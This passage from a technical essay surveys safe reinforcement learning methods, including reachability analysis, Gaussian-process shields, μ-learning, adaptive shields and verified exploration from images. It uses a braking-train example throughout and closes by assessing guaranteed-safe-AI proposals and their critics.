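Under these assumptions, the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability means something different from a crash limit in a constrained MDP. If δ is 0.01, there is at most a 1% chance that the margins are wrong anywhere, and if they are right, the system stays in the region in all 10,000 episodes. In simulation, the method trained a neural network to balance a pendulum, and the pendulum never fell during learning. However, stability is a narrow form of safety. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) points out that this kind of analysis does not consider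 constraints such as keeping away from a wall.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Fisac and colleagues handle such constraints with reachability analysis. They describe the machine's motion by an equation with two inputs, one for the controller and one for a disturbance that represents whatever the model leaves out. A function l(x) measures how far state x is from failure and is negative in failed states. The analysis treats control as a game:

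`V(x) = the smallest value of l from x onwards, if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible`

The Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation, determines V. The states where V is at least zero form the safe set, which is the continuous counterpart of the winning region in a safety game. Inside the safe set, the learning agent can take any action. At the boundary, the safety controller overrides the agent with the best action against the worst disturbance.

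For example, the train from earlier needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If a disturbance could reduce that braking by 0.5 metres per second squared, the train would need 33.3 metres, so with 30 metres of track left it would be outside the safe set. If data showed that the reduction never exceeds 0.1, the train would need only 26.3 metres and would be inside the set. A cautious bound on the disturbance therefore restricts learning, but the guarantee no longer holds if the real disturbance can exceed the bound.

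Fisac and colleagues use a Gaussian process to learn these bounds during operation. A worst-case analysis guarantees that the system stays safe during learning as long as the true disturbance lies within the bounds, which is likely but not certain. The safety controller also intervenes before the system reaches the boundary if new measurements cast doubt on the model. They tested this on a real four-rotor drone that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. The drone learned without crashing, and it retreated when the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not account for.

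*Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem* (2018) criticizes overriding the agent only at the boundary because sudden changes of control can have unexpected physical effects. The agent also has no information about where the unsafe regions are, so it may keep trying to enter them. JSC avoids the second problem by offering the agent only permitted actions.

The main obstacle is computation. Standard solvers calculate V on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. This is why Fisac and colleagues modelled the quadrotor as a point mass.

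They note that some systems have exact solutions that avoid the grid, and that others split into smaller parts that barely affect one another. If the parts do interact, treating each part's effect on the others as a disturbance preserves the guarantee but shrinks the safe set. Approximating V without bounding the error keeps the set larger, but then the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

### Recovery with a learned model

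A recent method avoids computing the full safe set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli start with a simple backup controller and a small region in which it can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, a Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup controller then took over. The shield allows the action only if the predicted states, including their uncertainty margins, stay safe and return to the small region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

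The designer must supply the backup controller and its region, and the system must start inside that region. The proof also requires smooth dynamics, bounded disturbances, reliable uncertainty margins and prediction errors that roughly follow a bell curve. The risks allowed at each step add up, so in the test with a hopping robot, where the allowed risk is 1 in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of a safe episode is only 90%.

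The observed results were better than that. At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test on all ten tasks. The table shows four of them, with the average reward followed by the measured probability of staying safe:

| Task | Recovery-based shield | CPO | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole at a target speed | 30.7; 100% | 152.0; 98.0% | 171.0; 81.1% |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3; 100% | −30.4; 99.5% | 73.2; 88.4% |
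| Reach a target past an awkward obstacle | 22.9; 100% | 15.3; 93.9% | 34.2; 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000; 100% | 1,005; 97.6% | 624; 0% |

CPO and the Lagrangian method had no backup controller, so the comparison favours the shield. The pole task also shows how much strict safety can reduce reward. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary safety violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to make its margins reliable.

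The hopping robot's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the shield intervened at every step and the backup controller earned the reward for staying upright. The robot has only 11 state variables, and Goodall and Belardinelli expect the calculations to become demanding above about 20 variables.

### How Fulton and Platzer compared their work

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer described constrained learning as choosing from a set of actions already known to be safe. That description fits a shield better than a constrained MDP, which limits a policy's average cost and may permit any individual action. They wrote that such methods gave weaker guarantees than JSC and did not relax their restrictions when the model failed. They conceded that others used more sophisticated learning algorithms than their own "naive Q-learning on a discretized state space". Their paper does not cite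 CPO or Berkenkamp's and Fisac's 2017 papers, although all three were online by May 2017.

In their 2019 paper, Fulton and Platzer write that CPO "nearly satisfies" its constraints during learning, which is a fair summary of the bound. They group a motion planner based on reachability analysis with shielding because both rely on a model of the environment. They want models that people can understand because every safety guarantee is relative to a model, and engineers can't tell what the guarantee covers unless they understand the model.

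This argument is strong against CPO, which has no model and guarantees only an approximate limit on average cost. But CPO can train a humanoid with 102 state variables without anyone writing down its physics, and building a dL proof for such a machine by hand would be very hard.

The argument is weaker against Berkenkamp's and Fisac's methods. Both can start from readable equations and learn only the errors in them, and Fisac's also finds the safe set without needing a person to supply an invariant. Their guarantees are still harder to inspect in one respect, because they depend on assumptions about how smoothly the unknown part of the system behaves. An engineer can check a braking rate on a test track, but no finite set of measurements can rule out a sudden change between the points measured.

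## What happens when the model is wrong, and how have later proposals responded?

Suppose the train from earlier is travelling at 10 metres per second with 41 metres of track left, but its worn brakes slow it by only 1.5 metres per second squared instead of the 2 in the model. The controller monitor uses the model's figure, so it lets the train accelerate. One second later, the train is moving at 11 metres per second and has 30.5 metres left. It now needs 40.3 metres to stop, so it will overrun the end of its track by nearly 10 metres whatever the agent does. If it had braked immediately, it would have stopped within 33.3 metres.

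The model monitor gives no warning during that second, because the train accelerates exactly as the model predicts. The monitor's check can fail only once the train starts braking and slows less than the model predicts. JSC then lets the agent choose any action, but by that point none can prevent the overrun.

Late detection is the most serious objection to proof-based safe learning, but there are two others. Someone has to write the equations, design the controller and find an invariant for each new machine. The monitors also need the exact value of every variable in the model, while a real vehicle has to estimate its position and speed from imperfect sensors.

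In the introduction to their 2019 paper, Fulton and Platzer write that proofs about a single well-modelled environment are necessary but not sufficient for safe learning. JSC's few crashes in their error-injection experiments illustrate the problem of inaccurate models.

### Keeping several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer's 2019 algorithm, μ-learning, starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the algorithm discards any candidate whose model monitor fails.

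Suppose the train's braking rate could be either 2 or 1.5 metres per second squared. Under the weaker rate, the train needs 50.8 metres to accelerate for a second and then stop, so with only 41 metres left it must brake. After one second of braking, its speed falls to 8 metres per second if the brakes are good and to 8.5 if they are worn. If it falls to 8, the algorithm discards the weaker rate. The train then has 32 metres left and can safely accelerate again, because it needs only 28.75 metres rather than the 35.5 required under the weaker rate.

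In this example, braking can help show which candidate model is wrong, but accelerating can't, because both candidates predict the same acceleration. An active version of μ-learning favours actions that can rule out candidates. Fulton and Platzer prove that this version almost certainly eliminates every wrong model eventually, provided that in every state, each wrong model would be exposed by some action that is safe under all the candidates.

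The safety theorem requires one of the original candidate models to be accurate. Observations never contradict that model, so the algorithm never discards it, and every action the agent takes is safe under it. The agent must also always have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining candidates. The train can always brake, but an aircraft might have no safe action if it must climb under one model and descend under another. Adding candidates makes it more likely that one is accurate, but it can make the agent more cautious or leave it with no permitted action.

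If no candidate is accurate, observations may eventually eliminate them all. The published algorithm then allows every action, because no models remain to rule any out. μ-learning therefore assumes that the set contains an accurate model, which is a weaker assumption than that one particular model is accurate.

Writing many models and proving them safe by hand would take a lot of work, so Fulton and Platzer introduce verification-preserving model updates. An update usually takes a model and the script that proves it safe, and produces a changed model with a script that proves the new version safe. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and makes the controller's guard stricter to match. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and requires the robot to keep clear of the whole circle. A third needs no initial model. It learns linear differential equations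 from recorded data, then derives a controller and a safety proof.

Fulton and Platzer tested μ-learning on adaptive cruise control, with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's relative acceleration. The factor stayed constant within each episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, μ-learning had no crashes, compared with 204 for JSC, and earned more reward. By design, the experiment's set of models included the true one, so the theorem predicts no crashes. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand and used a discretized version of the model, so the proofs do not cover the code that ran. They note that a verified compiler for dL models could remove this gap.

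### Agents that see only images

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, by Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, addresses the problem of observing the state. They point out that earlier methods read the positions of objects directly from a simulator, whereas their agent receives only images. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train a neural network to locate the objects that matter for safety, using synthetic pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background.

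During learning, the detector passes the objects' positions to a controller monitor extracted from a dL proof. If the agent proposes an unsafe action, the system replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. The agent still learns from the whole image, so the detector does not need to recognize objects that affect only the reward.

The safety theorem assumes that:

- every detected position is within a known distance ε of the true one;
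- the system starts in a safe state, and safe actions always lead to states with another safe action;
- the models of the environment and of the agent's behaviour include everything that can happen.

The dL model includes a margin for detection error. For example, if the train's position could be wrong by half a metre, the train would need 41.25 metres to accelerate, so 41 metres would no longer be enough.

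The agent encountered no unsafe states in four simulated environments, including a cruise-control task and a task in which the most rewarding policy was unsafe. The limit on detection error is hard to justify outside a simple simulator, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild. It has to hold for every image, so a detector that misses a pedestrian violates it. The proof does not cover the neural network that supplies the positions, and the third assumption leaves the problem of model accuracy unsolved.

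### Bounds that tighten with measurement

A finite set of models poorly represents a quantity that can take any value. If the candidate values for the train's braking are 1.5 and 2, the true value could still be 1.7. Feng and colleagues, including Platzer, argue that μ-learning's finite model families limit the kinds of uncertainty a designer can express. Their adaptive shields also support noisy measurements.

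An adaptive shield relies on a proof that contains unknown quantities. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the agent requests and θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps bounds on both and assumes the weakest braking they allow. Suppose φ is zero, the strongest braking the agent can request is 2 metres per second squared, and θ is known only to be at least 0.6. The shield must then plan for a braking rate of 1.2, at which a train moving at 10 metres per second needs 41.7 metres to stop. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.74, the stopping distance falls to 33.8 metres. The original proof still applies because it covers all values of the bounds.

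Each measurement contains random noise, so any bound based on it could be wrong. The designer sets a limit, ε, on the total probability of error, and each update of the bounds uses up part of it. Averaging measurements allows tighter bounds for the same probability of error. For example, if a sensor's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a bound with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong needs a margin of 0.48 after one reading but 0.10 after 25.

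The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose the measurements without seeing their values. Otherwise it could select the readings that happened to make the brakes look strong. For a similar reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

Feng and colleagues prove that the system remains safe indefinitely with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the initial bounds are correct and the environment fits the equations and the description of the noise. They tested the method in four simulated case studies, one of them with two kinds of track. The table shows average rewards from three training runs:

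| Case study | No shield | Crashes in training without a shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

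Neither kind of shield allowed a crash, but the crash counts are weak evidence about the size of the risk, since three of the case studies allowed a failure probability of only 1 in 10 million per episode. Testing such a low limit directly would take far more episodes than these experiments ran, so confidence that the shields meet it has to come from the proof and its assumptions. The rewards are more informative, because they show that measurement recovered most of the performance lost to a fixed, cautious model.

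Those assumptions can still fail. If the train's brakes fade as they heat up, θ is not constant, and a bound learned from cold brakes will be too optimistic. μ-learning has a similar weakness, because it never restores a model it has discarded. A designer who expects the brakes to fade can include this in the model, but neither method protects against kinds of change the designer did not anticipate. Feng and colleagues argue that their assumptions are at least easier to interpret and check than those of Gaussian-process methods.

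### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general, with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. In Fulton and Platzer's approach, `plant` corresponds to the world model, `safe` to the specification and KeYmaera X to the verifier.

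Despite this resemblance, Dalrymple and colleagues do not cite Fulton, Platzer, KeYmaera X or the 2018 shielding paper. The closest works they cite are a 2016 paper by Junges and others on safety-constrained reinforcement learning and a 2023 paper by Hasanbeig and others on reinforcement learning guided by logic. They mention both as examples of model-based algorithms with quantitative guarantees. An earlier proposal of this kind, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), cites no work by Fulton and Platzer or on shielding among its 95 references.

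The citations therefore contain no evidence that either proposal drew on proof-based safe learning. The similarity may come from a shared background in formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design back to a problem-solving program published in 1961. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, partly funded Fulton and Platzer's 2018 paper, but that does not show that the later proposals used the paper's ideas.

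Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest checking the world model while the system runs. If the model appears to be wrong, a trusted backup should take over and bring the system to a safe state. This approach is closer to ModelPlex's fallback than to JSC, which gives the learning agent more freedom when the model fails. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, the backup has its own world model with weaker assumptions, and the monitors should trigger it before danger arises. In the train example, a backup that takes over after the first sign of weak brakes would be too late.

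They give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- The model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
- An AI system can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
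- Every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The first answer is correct, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. If the probability of error is 1 in 10,000 per step, the guarantee falls to 37% after 10,000 steps. The second is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one harmful plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The advantage described in the third is real, since engineers can test an assumption about braking once someone has written it down, but they may not be able to write down all the assumptions that matter.

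### Does the approach extend beyond vehicles?

The train is an unusually favourable case. A few well-understood equations describe its motion, its safety condition is a single inequality, and braking is always available as a safe action. Drones and some industrial machines share many of them. A chatbot has none of these features, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even defining harmful advice is hard.

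The disagreement is sharpest in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a system for designing molecules that produces a design only with a proof that it is safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs are far beyond current science, partly because biologists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Other sceptics add that complete physical laws would not be enough, because a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics alone and would have to be inferred from data.

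They also accept that nobody may be able to write accurate models of people, economies or ecosystems by hand. They suggest using AI to learn such models, or describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. But if a self-driving car has to allow for every other driver swerving into it at any moment, it may never be able to join traffic.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that the effort is necessary anyway. They argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it. This argument is strong for software, whose possible states engineers can define precisely, but much weaker for a living cell, because without an accurate model there is no precise statement to prove.

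The two sides are closer on software. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to produce programs with proofs that, for example, nobody can log in without valid credentials. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety research and thinks that building verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The model can still be wrong for software. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

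### Proof effort and model accuracy

Much of the optimism about guaranteed safe AI concerns how much work proofs take. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon find proofs that are too difficult for people to find, and that people would need to trust only a short program that checks them. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, so the need for expert labour is a much weaker objection to dL than it was in 2018.

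Proofs were already taking less effort for the kind of system Fulton and Platzer studied. Feng and colleagues needed 32 proofs for their four case studies, and KeYmaera X completed 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. They estimate that an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make a model more accurate. Even if an AI system could prove the train theorem instantly, the train with worn brakes would still overrun by nearly 10 metres, because the theorem applies only to a train whose brakes match the model. AI can help indirectly by proposing many more models of how the brakes might fail and proving a controller safe for each one. Engineers would still have to test the brakes to find out which model fits, and until they did, the controller would have to allow for all of them.
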